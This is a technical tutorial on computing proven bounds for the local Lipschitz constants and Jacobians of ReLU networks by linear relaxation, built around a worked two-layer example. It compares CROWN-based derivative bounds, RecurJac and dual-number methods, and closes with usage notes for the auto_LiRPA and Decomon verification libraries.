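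The slopes of the bounding planes do not give a Lipschitz bound. In the example, CROWN's upper plane is $2x_1+2x_2+1$, whose gradient has norm 4, and its lower plane is $x_1+x_2$, whose gradient has norm 2. Both norms are well below 7. The planes only have to stay above or below the function, so they can be less steep than it is. For a single ReLU on $[-3,3]$, the upper line has slope 0.5 and the lower line may have slope 0, while the ReLU itself has slope 1 on half of the interval.

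A Lipschitz bound therefore needs a relaxation of the derivative. That calculation can reuse the pre-activation bounds to identify which ReLUs have a fixed slope on the region and which could have any slope from 0 to 1.

### Measuring change from the centre only

There is a weaker notion of local Lipschitz constant that is closer to the output problem. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, fix one nominal input $x_0$ and compare every other input with it:

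$$L(x_0,X)=\sup_{x\in X,\;x\ne x_0}\frac{\|f(x)-f(x_0)\|}{\|x-x_0\|}.$$

They call this the local Lipschitz constant, a name other researchers use for the constant over all pairs. Their constant can never exceed the pairwise constant because it covers fewer pairs. The pairwise constant is the largest value of $L(x_0,X)$ over all $x_0$ in $X$.

The centre-based constant is enough for many robustness questions, such as whether small changes to one particular photograph can alter its label. If every input in $X$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x_0$, then every output is within $\varepsilon L(x_0,X)$ of $f(x_0)$. The converse does not hold. In the running example with $x_0=(2,1)$, the output never moves by more than 6, but the path from $x_0$ to $(5/3,2/3)$ has ratio 7, so the centre-based constant is also 7.

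In other cases the two constants differ. The definition allows any nominal input, so take the corner $(3,2)$ of the same box, where the output is 11. The largest ratio is now 6.25, again at $(5/3,2/3)$, because any path from the corner to the steepest piece first has to cross a flatter one. The gap can be far larger. For a single ReLU, Avant and Morgansen proved that the ratio is greatest at the largest allowed input $\bar y$:

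$$L(y_0,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(\bar y)-\mathrm{ReLU}(y_0)}{\bar y-y_0}.$$

With $y_0=-9$ and inputs from $-19$ to 1, this ratio is $1/10$, while the pairwise constant is 1. The ratio is lower because the ReLU is flat over most of the distance from $-9$ to 1.

Avant and Morgansen use this reduction to bound the constant of a whole network in the Euclidean norm. In each layer, they multiply every row of the weight matrix by the constant of its ReLU, remove the columns for inputs known to be zero, and take the norm of the resulting matrix. Multiplying the current radius by that norm gives a radius for the next layer, and the product of all the norms bounds the network's centre-based constant. The method is fast enough for large image classifiers such as AlexNet and VGG-16. But because it multiplies one norm per layer, it ignores direction, as the plain layer product does.

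For two inputs $x$ and $y$ that both differ from $x_0$, a centre-based constant guarantees only

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|\le L(x_0,X)\left(\|x-x_0\|+\|y-x_0\|\right).$$

The right-hand side doesn't shrink as $x$ and $y$ approach each other. Showing that any two similar inputs in the region receive similar outputs, as some definitions of fairness require, therefore requires the pairwise constant. When two papers report local Lipschitz bounds for the same network, one bound may be smaller because it uses the centre-based definition, not because the method is tighter.

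## How does linear relaxation bound the derivative?

The chain rule expresses a network's Jacobian in terms of its weight matrices and the slopes of its activations. Shi and colleagues treat that calculation as a second network, attach it to the original, and run CROWN on both to get an upper bound on the Jacobian's norm. The matrix multiplications are linear, so CROWN handles them as it does in the original network. Two operations require new linear bounds: multiplying an uncertain Jacobian entry by an uncertain ReLU slope, and taking absolute values in the norm.

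### The backward graph

Number the layers from 1 to $n$, and let $J_i$ be the Jacobian of the output with respect to the values that enter layer $i$. The last layer is linear, so $J_n=W_n$. The chain rule gives the others one at a time:

$$J_i=J_{i+1}\,D_i\,W_i .$$

Here $D_i$ is a diagonal matrix with the slope of each activation in layer $i$. At a kink, the entry can be any slope the Clarke Jacobian allows. The last matrix in the chain, $J_1$, is the Jacobian with respect to the input, and we want to bound its largest norm over the region.

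Shi and colleagues call this chain the backward graph because it runs from the output weights towards the input, as backpropagation does. The original network is the forward graph. The two graphs are connected only through the pre-activation values, which determine the slopes in $D_i$. A program can build the backward graph by traversing the forward graph, much as automatic differentiation does, so the method also covers convolutions and other architectures.

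CROWN is a backward method, so on the backward graph it visits the layers of the original network from first to last. It starts at the norm, replaces the norm with an expression in $J_1$, then one in $J_2$, and continues until only $J_n=W_n$ remains.

In the running example, $p_1$ and $q_2$ are always positive on the box, so their slopes are 1. Write $s$ for the slope of the ReLU on $p_2$ and $d$ for the slope of the ReLU on $q_1$. Both can be anything from 0 to 1. The backward graph is then

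$$J_3=(2,\;1),$$
$$J_2=(2d,\;1)\,W_2=(1+2d,\;1-2d),$$
$$J_1=\bigl(1+2d,\;s(1-2d)\bigr)\,W_1=\bigl(1+2d+s(1-2d),\;\;1+2d-2s(1-2d)\bigr).$$

Setting $s$ and $d$ to 0 or 1 gives the four gradients $(1,1)$, $(2,-1)$, $(3,3)$ and $(2,5)$ found earlier. With many unknown slopes we can't check every combination, so we use the relaxation to bound the derivative.

The calculation needs intermediate bounds, just as the forward graph needs pre-activation bounds. A program first bounds every pre-activation value and identifies which slopes these bounds determine. It then bounds the entries of $J_{n-1}$, then $J_{n-2}$, and so on down to $J_1$, with a separate CROWN pass for each matrix. A final pass bounds the norm.

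The input $x$ does not appear in the final expression, which ends in the constant matrix $W_n$. All information about the region enters through the pre-activation bounds. On the smaller box of radius 0.25 around $(2,0.3)$, these bounds fix both slopes, at $s=1$ and $d=0$, so $J_1=(2,-1)$ and the derivative bound is 3, which is the exact Lipschitz constant on that box.

### An uncertain entry times an uncertain slope

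An entry $J$ of $J_{i+1}$ multiplies the slope $\delta$ of a ReLU. Earlier passes give the bounds $L \le J \le U$.

If the pre-activation bounds determine the ReLU's slope, the product $\delta J$ is either 0 or $J$, and no relaxation is necessary. This condition is slightly stricter than the condition for a ReLU to be linear in the forward graph. A ReLU whose lower pre-activation bound is exactly 0 is linear within its bounds, but its slope at 0 can be anything from 0 to 1, so Shi and colleagues treat the slope as known only if zero lies outside the bounds.

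If the slope is unknown but the sign of $J$ is known, the exact limits are linear in $J$:

$$0\le\delta J\le J\quad\text{if }L\ge0,\qquad\qquad J\le\delta J\le0\quad\text{if }U\le0.$$

This always holds in the last hidden layer, because the entries of $J_n=W_n$ are fixed numbers. In the running example, it gives $0\le2d\le2$.

The remaining case is $L<0<U$ with $\delta$ anywhere in $[0,1]$. For a given $J$, the product can be as large as $\max(J,0)$ and as small as $\min(J,0)$. The upper limit is the ReLU function applied to $J$, and the lower limit is the same function flipped in both directions, $-\mathrm{ReLU}(-J)$. Each limit has a kink at zero, so Shi and colleagues replace it by the chord between its values at $L$ and $U$:

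$$\frac{-L}{U-L}\,(J-U)\;\le\;\delta J\;\le\;\frac{U}{U-L}\,(J-L).$$

For $L=-1$ and $U=1$, the chords are $\tfrac12(J-1)$ and $\tfrac12(J+1)$. We can measure how loose the chords are by comparing areas on a plot of $\delta J$ against $J$. The possible points fill two triangles with a total area of $\tfrac12(L^2+U^2)$, which is 1 here. The chords enclose an area of $\tfrac12(U-L)^2$, or 2. The constant bounds $L \le \delta J \le U$ enclose $(U-L)^2$, or 4. So the chords always enclose half the area that the constant bounds do, and they come close to the true region when $[L,U]$ is almost entirely on one side of zero.

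A library that can already relax ReLUs can relax this product by inserting two ReLU nodes into the backward graph, one for each limit, and applying the usual upper line to each. It doesn't use the ReLU's lower line, which has the adjustable slope $\alpha$, so the backward graph has no slopes to optimise. The forward graph still has them, and improving them can reduce the number of unstable neurons.

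It may seem simpler to use a general rule for the product of two variables. Two valid upper bounds of this kind are

$$\delta J\le U\delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad\delta J\le J-L+L\delta .$$

If a program uses only the first inequality and sets $\delta$ to its largest value, it gets the constant bound $\delta J\le U$. Shi and colleagues mention that an earlier relaxation for products of two variables would be about this loose. If we instead weight the first inequality by $-L/(U-L)$ and the second by $U/(U-L)$ and add them, the terms in $\delta$ cancel, leaving exactly the upper chord.

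### The absolute values in the norm

The $\ell_\infty$ norm of the Jacobian is its largest absolute row sum, so a program can bound each row separately and take the largest bound. In each row, we need an upper bound on the sum of the absolute values $|J|$ of the entries $J$, so we only need a line that bounds $|J|$ from above.

If the sign of an entry is known, $|J|$ is either $J$ or $-J$ and is already linear. Otherwise, the absolute value is a convex function on $[L,U]$, and the chord lies above it:

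$$|J|\;\le\;\frac{U+L}{U-L}\,J-\frac{2LU}{U-L}\qquad\text{if }L<0<U.$$

The line meets the absolute value at both ends, where it equals $|L|$ and $U$. A horizontal line at the larger of these two numbers is also valid, but it does not depend on $J$. This dependence matters because the entries of one row share the same slopes. When CROWN adds up the row before substituting, the effects of a slope that raises one entry and lowers another can partly cancel.

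Bounds on individual entries also work for other norms. In *RecurJac*, Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018) form a matrix $M$ from the larger of $|L|$ and $|U|$ for each entry, and bound the Lipschitz constant in any $\ell_p$ norm by $\|M\|_p$. This works because replacing every entry with a non-negative number at least as large as its absolute value never lowers the norm. In the running example, the bounds derived below give $M=(3,5)$, which has Euclidean length 5.83, while the steepest gradient, $(2,5)$, has length 5.39. Shi and colleagues designed their method for $\ell_\infty$ and warn that the bounds may become much looser in norms such as $\ell_2$, because bound propagation handles one entry at a time.

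### The running example, line by line

To keep the formulas short, write $r=2d$ for the relaxed product in the last hidden layer, so that $0\le r\le2$. The two entries of $J_2$ are

$$a=1+r\in[1,3],\qquad b=1-r\in[-1,1].$$

The first layer multiplies $a$ by a known slope of 1 and $b$ by the unknown slope $s$. With $t=sb$, the Jacobian with respect to the input is

$$J_1=(a+t,\;\;a-2t).$$

The entry $b$ can have either sign and $s$ is unknown, so $t$ is the hard case.

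Start with constant bounds. If all we know is that $t$ lies in $[-1,1]$ and $a$ in $[1,3]$, then

$$a+t\in[1-1,\;3+1]=[0,4],\qquad a-2t\in[1-2,\;3+2]=[-1,5].$$

The largest absolute values are 4 and 5, so the Lipschitz bound is 9. The value 4 can't be reached, because it requires $a=3$ and $t=1$ together. But $a$ is 3 only when $r=2$, which makes $b=-1$, so $t$ can't be positive.

The chords keep this connection. They give

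$$\tfrac12(b-1)\;\le\;t\;\le\;\tfrac12(b+1).$$

For the first entry of $J_1$, whose coefficient on $t$ is positive, the upper bound uses the upper chord and the lower bound uses the lower one:

$$a+t\le a+\tfrac12b+\tfrac12=(1+r)+\tfrac12(1-r)+\tfrac12=2+\tfrac12r\le3,$$
$$a+t\ge a+\tfrac12b-\tfrac12=(1+r)+\tfrac12(1-r)-\tfrac12=1+\tfrac12r\ge1.$$

For the second entry the coefficient is $-2$, so the chords change places:

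$$a-2t\le a-(b-1)=(1+r)-(1-r)+1=1+2r\le5,$$
$$a-2t\ge a-(b+1)=(1+r)-(1-r)-1=2r-1\ge-1.$$

The entries therefore lie in $[1,3]$ and $[-1,5]$, which are their true ranges over the four gradients. Adding the largest absolute values gives $3+5=8$, which is still too high because the first entry is 3 only for the gradient $(3,3)$ and the second is 5 only for $(2,5)$.

Relaxing the norm in the same pass removes this last error. The first entry is always positive, so its absolute value is the entry itself. The second lies in $[-1,5]$, and its chord is

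$$|a-2t|\le\tfrac23(a-2t)+\tfrac53 .$$

Adding the two entries and collecting the terms gives

$$\|J_1\|_\infty\le(a+t)+\tfrac23(a-2t)+\tfrac53=\tfrac53a-\tfrac13t+\tfrac53 .$$

The coefficient of $t$ is now negative, so an upper bound needs the lower chord, $t\ge\tfrac12(b-1)$:

$$\tfrac53a-\tfrac13t+\tfrac53\;\le\;\tfrac53a-\tfrac16(b-1)+\tfrac53\;=\;\tfrac53a-\tfrac16b+\tfrac{11}6 .$$

Finally, substitute $a=1+r$ and $b=1-r$:

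$$\tfrac53(1+r)-\tfrac16(1-r)+\tfrac{11}6=\tfrac{11}6r+\tfrac{10}3\;\le\;\tfrac{11}3+\tfrac{10}3=7 .$$

This equals the exact local Lipschitz constant. The maximum occurs at $r=2$, where $b=-1$ and the lower chord gives $t=-1$, so the relaxed Jacobian is $(2,5)$. This is a real gradient of the network because both chords happen to touch the functions they replace at this point and add no error.

### What the optimality theorem guarantees

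Shi and colleagues prove that no other pair of lines bounds the product $\delta J$ more tightly. Any line that lies on or above $\delta J$ for every $J$ in $[L,U]$ and every $\delta$ in $[0,1]$ is either the upper chord or strictly above it at every point between $L$ and $U$. The matching statement holds for lower lines.

At $J=L<0$, the product can be 0, so any valid upper line must be at least 0 there. At $J=U>0$, the product can be $U$, so the line must be at least $U$ there. The chord takes exactly these values at the two ends. Any other valid line is higher at one end and no lower at the other, so it lies above the chord everywhere in between. The lower line must be at most $L$ at the left end and at most 0 at the right.

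A ReLU is convex, so its forward relaxation has a single tightest upper line. No lower line is tighter than all the others, so α-CROWN searches among them. In the backward graph, the lower limit $\min(J,0)$ is concave, so its chord is the tightest lower line.

The guarantee applies to a single neuron with given bounds $L$ and $U$. It covers only lines in $J$ and assumes that $\delta$ can take any value in $[0,1]$ regardless of $J$. In a real network, the slope $\delta$ and $J$ both depend on the input. A relaxation that used this dependence, or handled several neurons together, could be tighter without contradicting the theorem. The theorem also does not guarantee that the final Lipschitz bound is close to the true constant.

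### From Fast-Lip to RecurJac

Methods for bounding the Jacobian existed before anyone described them as linear relaxation. In 2018, Weng and colleagues introduced Fast-Lip, which bounds the Jacobian of ReLU networks layer by layer. Zhang and colleagues report that its bounds quickly become less useful as networks get deeper. They designed RecurJac to slow this decline and to handle activations besides ReLU.

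The trouble with a layer-by-layer calculation is that it replaces a whole layer's Jacobian with intervals before going on, so it forgets which entries depend on the same slopes. To see this, change the output weights of the running example from $(2,1)$ to $(2,3)$ and leave everything else alone. The pre-activation bounds stay the same, and the hidden-layer Jacobian becomes

$$a=3+r\in[3,5],\qquad b=3-r\in[1,3].$$

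Both entries are now positive. The first entry of $J_1$ is still $a+sb$, and interval arithmetic bounds it above by $5+3=8$. But $a$ and $b$ can't both reach their maximum at once, because increasing $r$ raises one and lowers the other.

RecurJac uses the known sign. Because $b$ is positive, $a+sb$ is largest when $s=1$, whatever the exact value of $b$. We can therefore replace the slope with 1 and multiply the weight matrices on either side of it into one. This leaves the same problem for a network with one layer fewer, which RecurJac solves recursively. In this example, the merged weights contain $a+b=(3+r)+(3-r)=6$. The uncertain $r$ cancels, so the upper bound drops from 8 to the true maximum of 6. According to Zhang and colleagues, the recursion increases computation by at most a factor equal to the number of layers.

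This trick fails when an entry's sign is unknown, because the best slope depends on the sign. RecurJac then replaces the product with a constant, $L$ or $U$ times the largest possible slope. In the original running example, $b\in[-1,1]$ is such an entry, so RecurJac gives the same bound of 9 as the constant bounds above. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, Zhang and colleagues also refine the method by adding all entries of a row with known signs and bounding their sum as a whole. This doesn't help here, since only one of the two entries, the one in $[0,4]$, has a known sign.

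Shi and colleagues show that RecurJac is their method with horizontal lines in place of the chords. They prove this one layer at a time, starting from the output. In the last two layers, the two methods compute the same Jacobian bounds. In earlier layers, they differ only for entries with $L<0<U$, where RecurJac uses the horizontal lines.

RecurJac uses these horizontal lines even when the ReLU's slope is known to be 1, where the product is just $J$ and needs no relaxation. On the box of radius 0.1 around $(2,2/3)$ in the original example, $p_2$ is always positive, so $s=1$, while $q_1$ still changes sign. The first entry of $J_1$ is $a+b=(1+r)+(1-r)=2$ at every point. RecurJac treats $b$ as an unrelated number in $[-1,1]$ and gets $[0,4]$, so its final bound is again 9. Linear propagation keeps $b$ as an expression, so the entry simplifies to 2 and the final bound is 7, the exact value on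 this box.

If both methods start from the same pre-activation bounds, chords can never give a worse final bound than RecurJac. On the interval $[L,U]$ the chords lie inside the horizontal lines, so RecurJac's relaxation allows every combination of values that the chords allow. Tighter bounds in one layer then lead to tighter intervals, and tighter chords, in the next. Yet Shi and colleagues list one small network for which the RecurJac program returned 15.45 and theirs, without branch and bound, returned 16.00. The most likely reason is that the two programs used different pre-activation bounds.

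### Where exactness ends

The bound of 7 in the running example is exact because the chords touch the true functions at the worst point. In the version with output weights $(2,3)$, they don't touch there, so the bound is not exact.

Its true constant is 10, from the gradient $(5,5)$ at $s=0$ and $d=1$. Since $b$ is positive, $t=sb$ lies between 0 and $b$, and linear bounds put the two entries of $J_1$ in $[3,6]$ and $[-3,5]$. The chord for the second absolute value is $\tfrac14(a-2t)+\tfrac{15}4$. The sum is then

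$$(a+t)+\tfrac14(a-2t)+\tfrac{15}4=\tfrac54a+\tfrac12t+\tfrac{15}4 .$$

The coefficient of $t$ is positive, so $t$ becomes $b$, and substituting $a=3+r$ and $b=3-r$ gives

$$\tfrac54(3+r)+\tfrac12(3-r)+\tfrac{15}4=9+\tfrac34r\le10.5 .$$

The relaxed maximum is at the gradient $(6,3)$, whose norm is 9. Its second entry, 3, is well inside the interval $[-3,5]$, and the chord's value at 3 is 4.5. This overestimate of 1.5 gives $(6,3)$ a larger relaxed value than the gradient with the largest norm.

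| Calculation | Output weights $(2,1)$ | Output weights $(2,3)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 18 | 30 |
| Intervals, backward layer by layer | 9 | 13 |
| RecurJac | 9 | 11 |
| Chords for the products, largest absolute values added | 8 | 11 |
| Chords for the products and the norm | 7 | 10.5 |
| Exact constant | 7 | 10 |

A different kind of error comes from treating the slopes as independent. In both versions of the example, all four on/off combinations occur somewhere in the box, so nothing is lost. Now consider the network

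$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

on the interval from $-1$ to 1. It equals $x$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The backward graph gives $J_1=\delta_1+\delta_2$, where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the slopes of the two ReLUs. Each slope can be 1 somewhere in the interval, so the bound is 2, no better than the layer product. At any nonzero input exactly one of the two ReLUs is on, but the pre-activation bounds record a separate interval for each neuron and can't express this.

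Tighter chords would not improve the bound, because $\delta_1+\delta_2$ is already linear and CROWN maximises it exactly. Better pre-activation bounds would not help either, because both intervals are already exact. The bound is still valid, because including impossible slope combinations can only raise the maximum.

### Slopes in a general interval

For an activation other than ReLU, the same construction works once we know the range of its slope. Suppose the pre-activation bounds show that $\delta$ lies in $[m,M]$. For a fixed $J$, the product $\delta J$ is then between $\min(mJ,MJ)$ and $\max(mJ,MJ)$. These limits look like leaky ReLUs, with a bend at zero and a different slope on each side. If the sign of $J$ is known, they are straight lines. If $L<0<U$, the chords are

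$$\frac{(mU-ML)\,J+(M-m)LU}{U-L}\;\le\;\delta J\;\le\;\frac{(MU-mL)\,J-(M-m)LU}{U-L}.$$

This is the ReLU formula when $m=0$ and $M=1$. If $m=M$, both sides equal $mJ$, so the error is zero. The endpoint argument from the optimality theorem applies unchanged, though Shi and colleagues state the theorem only for ReLU.

For S-shaped activations, $m$ and $M$ are easy to find because the slope is greatest at zero and decreases on both sides. If the interval contains zero, $M$ is the slope at zero and $m$ is the slope at the endpoint farther from zero. If the interval lies on one side of zero, $M$ is the slope at the endpoint nearer zero and $m$ is the slope at the other endpoint. For the hyperbolic tangent, the slope ranges from about 0.01 to 1 on $[-3,3]$ and from about 0.01 to 0.42 on $[1,3]$.

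A ReLU's slope is either known exactly or could be anything from 0 to 1, so shrinking the box tightens the bound only when some neuron becomes stable. The hyperbolic tangent is smooth, so the range of its slope narrows gradually as the box shrinks, though the slope is never known exactly, even for neurons that stay far from zero.

RecurJac requires activations whose slope is never negative. This excludes GELU, whose slope falls to about $-0.13$ for some negative inputs. The formula with minima and maxima has no such restriction, because $\max(mJ,MJ)$ is convex in $J$ for any signs of $m$ and $M$.

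Max-pooling, which passes on the largest of several values, isn't an activation of a single neuron, but Zhang and colleagues rewrite it with ReLUs:

$$\max(h_1,h_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1-h_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-h_2).$$

Larger groups are handled in pairs, so the number of extra layers grows with $\log k$ for a group of $k$ values. The last two terms are the identity network from above. If $h_2$ can have either sign, independent slopes allow these terms a combined derivative of 2, although they sum to $h_2$ and the true derivative is 1. This error doesn't arise if a ReLU comes directly before the pooling, because $h_2$ is then never negative. A program that detects this may replace the two terms with $h_2$, which gives $\max(h_1,h_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1-h_2)+h_2$.

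### Carrying derivatives forward with dual numbers

Jacobian bounds can also be computed in the same direction as the network itself. Laurel, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Dual Number Abstraction for Static Analysis of Clarke Jacobians*, attach two intervals to every quantity in a program, one for its value and one for its derivative:

$$[a,b]+[c,d]\,\varepsilon .$$

The notation comes from dual numbers, a standard tool of automatic differentiation. Since $\varepsilon^2=0$, multiplying $u+u'\varepsilon$ by $v+v'\varepsilon$ gives $uv+(uv'+u'v)\varepsilon$, where the coefficient of $\varepsilon$ is the derivative given by the product rule. Laurel and colleagues define each arithmetic operation for these intervals, along with operations that have kinks, including minimum and maximum. They prove that the derivative intervals contain the Clarke Jacobian.

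In the running example, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ starts at 1. The ReLU on $p_2$ turns its derivative of 1 into $[0,1]$, so $q_1$ has derivative $1-[0,1]=[0,1]$ and $q_2$ has $1+[0,1]=[1,2]$. The output's derivative is in $2\cdot[0,1]+[1,2]=[1,4]$. The same steps for $x_2$ give $[-1,7]$, and the Lipschitz bound is $4+7=11$. This is looser than the 9 from constant bounds on the backward graph, because $q_1$ and $q_2$ both depend on the slope of the ReLU on $p_2$, and the intervals don't keep track of this shared dependence.

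A forward calculation needs one pass per input, while the backward graph needs one per output. For an image with thousands of pixels and ten labels, the backward graph is the obvious choice. Laurel and colleagues study questions with very few inputs, such as how much a classifier's scores change as someone rotates an image or alters its contrast, where the only input is the angle or contrast level. Their tool, DeepJ, handles the image operation and the network together, including divisions that a method built only for neural networks would not support.

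One of their examples changes the contrast of a pixel with brightness 0.95 by computing

$$\max\left(0,\;\min\left(1,\;\frac{0.95-0.5c}{1-c}\right)\right)$$

for a contrast parameter $c$ between 0 and 0.1. Interval arithmetic puts the fraction in $[0.9,1.05]$ and its derivative in $[0.4,0.62]$. Since the fraction might exceed 1, where the minimum makes the result constant, DeepJ has to include a derivative of 0 and widens the interval to $[0,0.62]$. In fact, the fraction reaches 1 only at $c=0.1$, and before that the derivative stays between 0.45 and 0.56.

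## What do auto_LiRPA and Decomon each provide?

Both libraries take a trained network and a region of inputs and return proven bounds on the outputs. auto_LiRPA can also bound Jacobians and local Lipschitz constants, using the method of Shi and colleagues. Decomon has no documented function for this, so a Keras user has to write the derivative as a separate model or move the network to PyTorch.

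### How auto_LiRPA reads a network

The user writes the network as an ordinary PyTorch module and wraps it in the `BoundedModule` class. According to auto_LiRPA's *API Usage*, the wrapper needs the model and a dummy input of the right shape, though the batch size may differ. The library identifies the model's operations through ONNX, a common exchange format for neural networks, and assigns each one a `Bound` class that can propagate bounds through it.

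The main methods of a `Bound` class correspond to the propagation schemes described earlier. `interval_propagate` propagates intervals, `bound_forward` propagates linear bounds from input to output, and `bound_backward` performs the CROWN substitution. `bound_backward` receives the coefficients accumulated from the later layers and returns coefficients for the operation's inputs, plus a constant. In the running example, the second ReLU layer receives the coefficients $(2,1)$ for the upper bound and returns $(1,1)$ with the constant 3, which corresponds to the step from $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(q_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(q_2)$ to $q_1+q_2+3$.

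The region is a separate object. `PerturbationLpNorm` describes a norm ball of any order $p\ge1$, and the user attaches it to the centre point by making a `BoundedTensor`. Another class covers changes to a limited number of coordinates, and a third covers replacing words with synonyms. Norm balls are the natural choice for Lipschitz bounds because they are convex. auto_LiRPA's *Examples* also include a network whose weights vary while its input stays fixed, which works because weights are also inputs to the graph.

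Adapting the code in auto_LiRPA's *Quick Start* to the running example gives:

```python
net = nn.Sequential(nn.Linear(2, 2), nn.ReLU(),
                    nn.Linear(2, 2), nn.ReLU(), nn.Linear(2, 1))
# copy W1, b1, W2, b2, W3, b3 into the three linear layers

model = BoundedModule(net, torch.zeros(1, 2))
box = PerturbationLpNorm(norm=np.inf, eps=1.0)
x = BoundedTensor(torch.tensor([[2.0, 1.0]]), box)
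lb, ub = model.compute_bounds(x=(x,), method="CROWN")
```

The call returns a lower and an upper bound for every output. Here they should be 1 and 11, the CROWN bounds computed by hand earlier, but this depends on which lower line the library uses for an unstable ReLU. auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options* page lists five rules for choosing this line. The default, `adaptive`, uses slope 1 when the slope of the upper line is "greater than one" and slope 0 otherwise. Read literally, this rule would always give slope 0, because the upper line of an unstable ReLU has slope $u/(u-l)$, which is less than 1. The threshold is presumably one half, as in the CROWN rule the page refers to. Both unstable neurons in the running example have an upper slope of exactly 0.5, so either threshold gives slope 0.

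Changing the `method` argument to `IBP`, `CROWN-IBP` or `alpha-CROWN` switches the propagation scheme, and the results should match the output bounds in the earlier table.

### Arguments that affect what the bounds mean

With `return_A=True`, `compute_bounds` also returns the coefficients of the bounding planes between any two nodes the user names. The running example showed that these coefficients do not bound the gradient.

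Users can also supply bounds for hidden layers. The library uses bounds in `interm_bounds` without recomputing them. It compares bounds in `reference_bounds` with its own and keeps the tighter of the two. Passing estimates to either argument is unsafe. For example, if someone samples 1,000 inputs and passes a neuron's observed range as a reference, that range will usually be tighter than the proven one, so the library will use it and the final bound may be false.

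The argument `C` adds a linear layer after the last node, usually to turn class scores into differences between scores. This is convenient for output bounds but wrong for gradient norms. For example, the scores $f_1(x)=x$ and $f_2(x)=-x$ each have a gradient norm of 1, so applying `C` to those norms would give a difference of 0, although $f_1-f_2=2x$ has Lipschitz constant 2. To bound how fast the margin between two scores changes, one has to subtract the scores inside the network and then differentiate.

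### The route to derivative bounds

auto_LiRPA has supported derivatives since November 2022, according to the copy of its README on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The README lists the Jacobian, Jacobian-vector products and local Lipschitz constants as quantities the library can bound, and refers users to `examples/vision/jacobian.py` for all three.

The documentation's examples page has no section on that script, and the auto_LiRPA index of documented classes and functions has no entry for a Jacobian or a Lipschitz constant, so someone who reads only the API reference could easily conclude that the feature doesn't exist.

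The general pattern is the same as for outputs. Users write the quantity they want as a forward computation, and the library finds the bounds. For a Lipschitz bound, that computation has to contain the derivative, and the README speaks of graphs "containing Jacobian operators". In outline, with `jacobian` as a placeholder for the library's own operator:

```python
class GradientNorm(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
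        y = net(x)
        J = jacobian(y, x)        # placeholder name
        return J.abs().sum(dim=-1)
```

This is a schematic; the official script shows the operator's real name and how to call it. Wrapping such a module in `BoundedModule` produces the forward and backward graphs together. The upper bound from `compute_bounds` is then the local Lipschitz bound in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, with one value per output, and the largest value is a bound for the whole network. The lower bound is of little use here because it limits the smallest gradient norm in the region, not the largest. Setting `bound_lower=False` skips it.

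Returning `J` itself gives an interval for each partial derivative, $[1,3]$ and $[-1,5]$ in the running example. Relaxing the norm in the same pass gave the tighter bound earlier, so it is better to compute the norm inside the module than afterwards from these intervals.

A Jacobian-vector product, $Jv$ for a chosen vector $v$, is the rate at which the output changes as the input moves in the direction $v$. For $v=(1,-1)$ in the running example, it is the first partial derivative minus the second. Subtracting the two intervals gives $[1-5,\;3+1]=[-4,4]$. If the product is part of the graph, the shared terms cancel before the relaxation:

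$$J_1v=(a+t)-(a-2t)=3t,\qquad -1\le t\le1,$$

so the bounds are $[-3,3]$. The four gradients give the values 0, 3, 0 and $-3$, so this is the exact range. A Jacobian-vector product is also a smaller object than the Jacobian. For a network with 3,072 inputs and ten outputs it has 10 entries, and the Jacobian has 30,720.

### Which operators have derivative bounds

Shi and colleagues developed the ReLU case. In December 2025 the developers announced support for more nonlinear operators, such as the hyperbolic tangent and the sigmoid, in graphs that contain Jacobians. They intended this support for proving that a continuous-time control system is stable, which requires the rate of change of a function along the system's motion.

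The library supports more functions for output bounds than for derivative bounds, including max-pooling, sine, cosine and GELU, all with adjustable lines. The README doesn't mention derivative bounds for these functions, and its two examples from December 2025 don't establish the full list of functions that support them. A user with a GELU network would need to test whether the library accepts the derivative graph before relying on it.

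Users can add their own operators to auto_LiRPA. Under the library's *Custom Operators* instructions, the user defines the operation with a rule for exporting it to ONNX, wraps it in a PyTorch module, writes its `Bound` class, and passes a dictionary that maps the operation's name to that class. These instructions, like the methods in the API reference, cover the operator's values but not how to specify its slope, so following them is enough for output bounds but perhaps not for derivative bounds.

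With `alpha-CROWN` slope optimisation, the option `fix_intermediate_layer_bounds` is on by default, so the library optimises only the last layer's bounds. This should not improve the Lipschitz bound of a ReLU network, because the adjustable slopes are all in the forward graph, whose pre-activation bounds stay fixed. Turning the option off lets the library optimise those bounds too, though this takes more computation. The documentation doesn't cover this case, but this conclusion follows from how the two graphs connect.

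### The library and the code from the 2022 paper

Shi and colleagues released their paper's code in a separate repository, Local-Lipschitz-Constants. The auto_LiRPA README lists that repository among works that use the library, and lists the bounding algorithm as part of the library. For a new project, the library is the better starting point because it later gained support for the hyperbolic tangent and the sigmoid.

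The separate repository is still useful for reproducing the paper, because some of the paper's results rely on branch and bound. auto_LiRPA can split unstable neurons, but its developers describe this for output verification and don't describe a ready-made branch-and-bound procedure for Lipschitz constants. A call to the library may therefore return a looser bound than the paper reports for the same network.

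Code from 2022 may also need an older environment than current auto_LiRPA, which requires Python 3.11 and PyTorch 2.0 or later. An auto_LiRPA README from July 2024 still listed Python 3.7 as supported and PyTorch 1.11 as recommended, and it already included the Jacobian example in its list.

### Decomon: bounding layers for Keras

Decomon is a library from the aircraft manufacturer Airbus. Airbus' *Decomon* states that the library aims to bring formal certification of neural networks into safety-critical systems, and that it complements existing tools for Keras users. Keras 3 can run on TensorFlow, PyTorch and other backends, so using Keras no longer ties a user to TensorFlow.

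Decomon converts a Keras model layer by layer into another Keras model that outputs bounds instead of predictions. Ducoffe's slides show a `Dense` layer (a matrix multiplication plus bias) becoming a `DecomonDense` layer, and an activation becoming a `DecomonActivation`. Keras users often write the activation as an option of the `Dense` layer, in which case the converter separates the two because only the activation needs relaxation.

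Decomon's forward modes are `ibp`, `affine` and `hybrid`, and hybrid is the default in much of the package. Backward propagation can use any of the three, or CROWN itself, as the oracle. As in auto_LiRPA, the bounds are differentiable, so a training procedure can use them in its loss. Ducoffe describes training with a loss that penalises the upper and lower output bounds as well as the prediction error.

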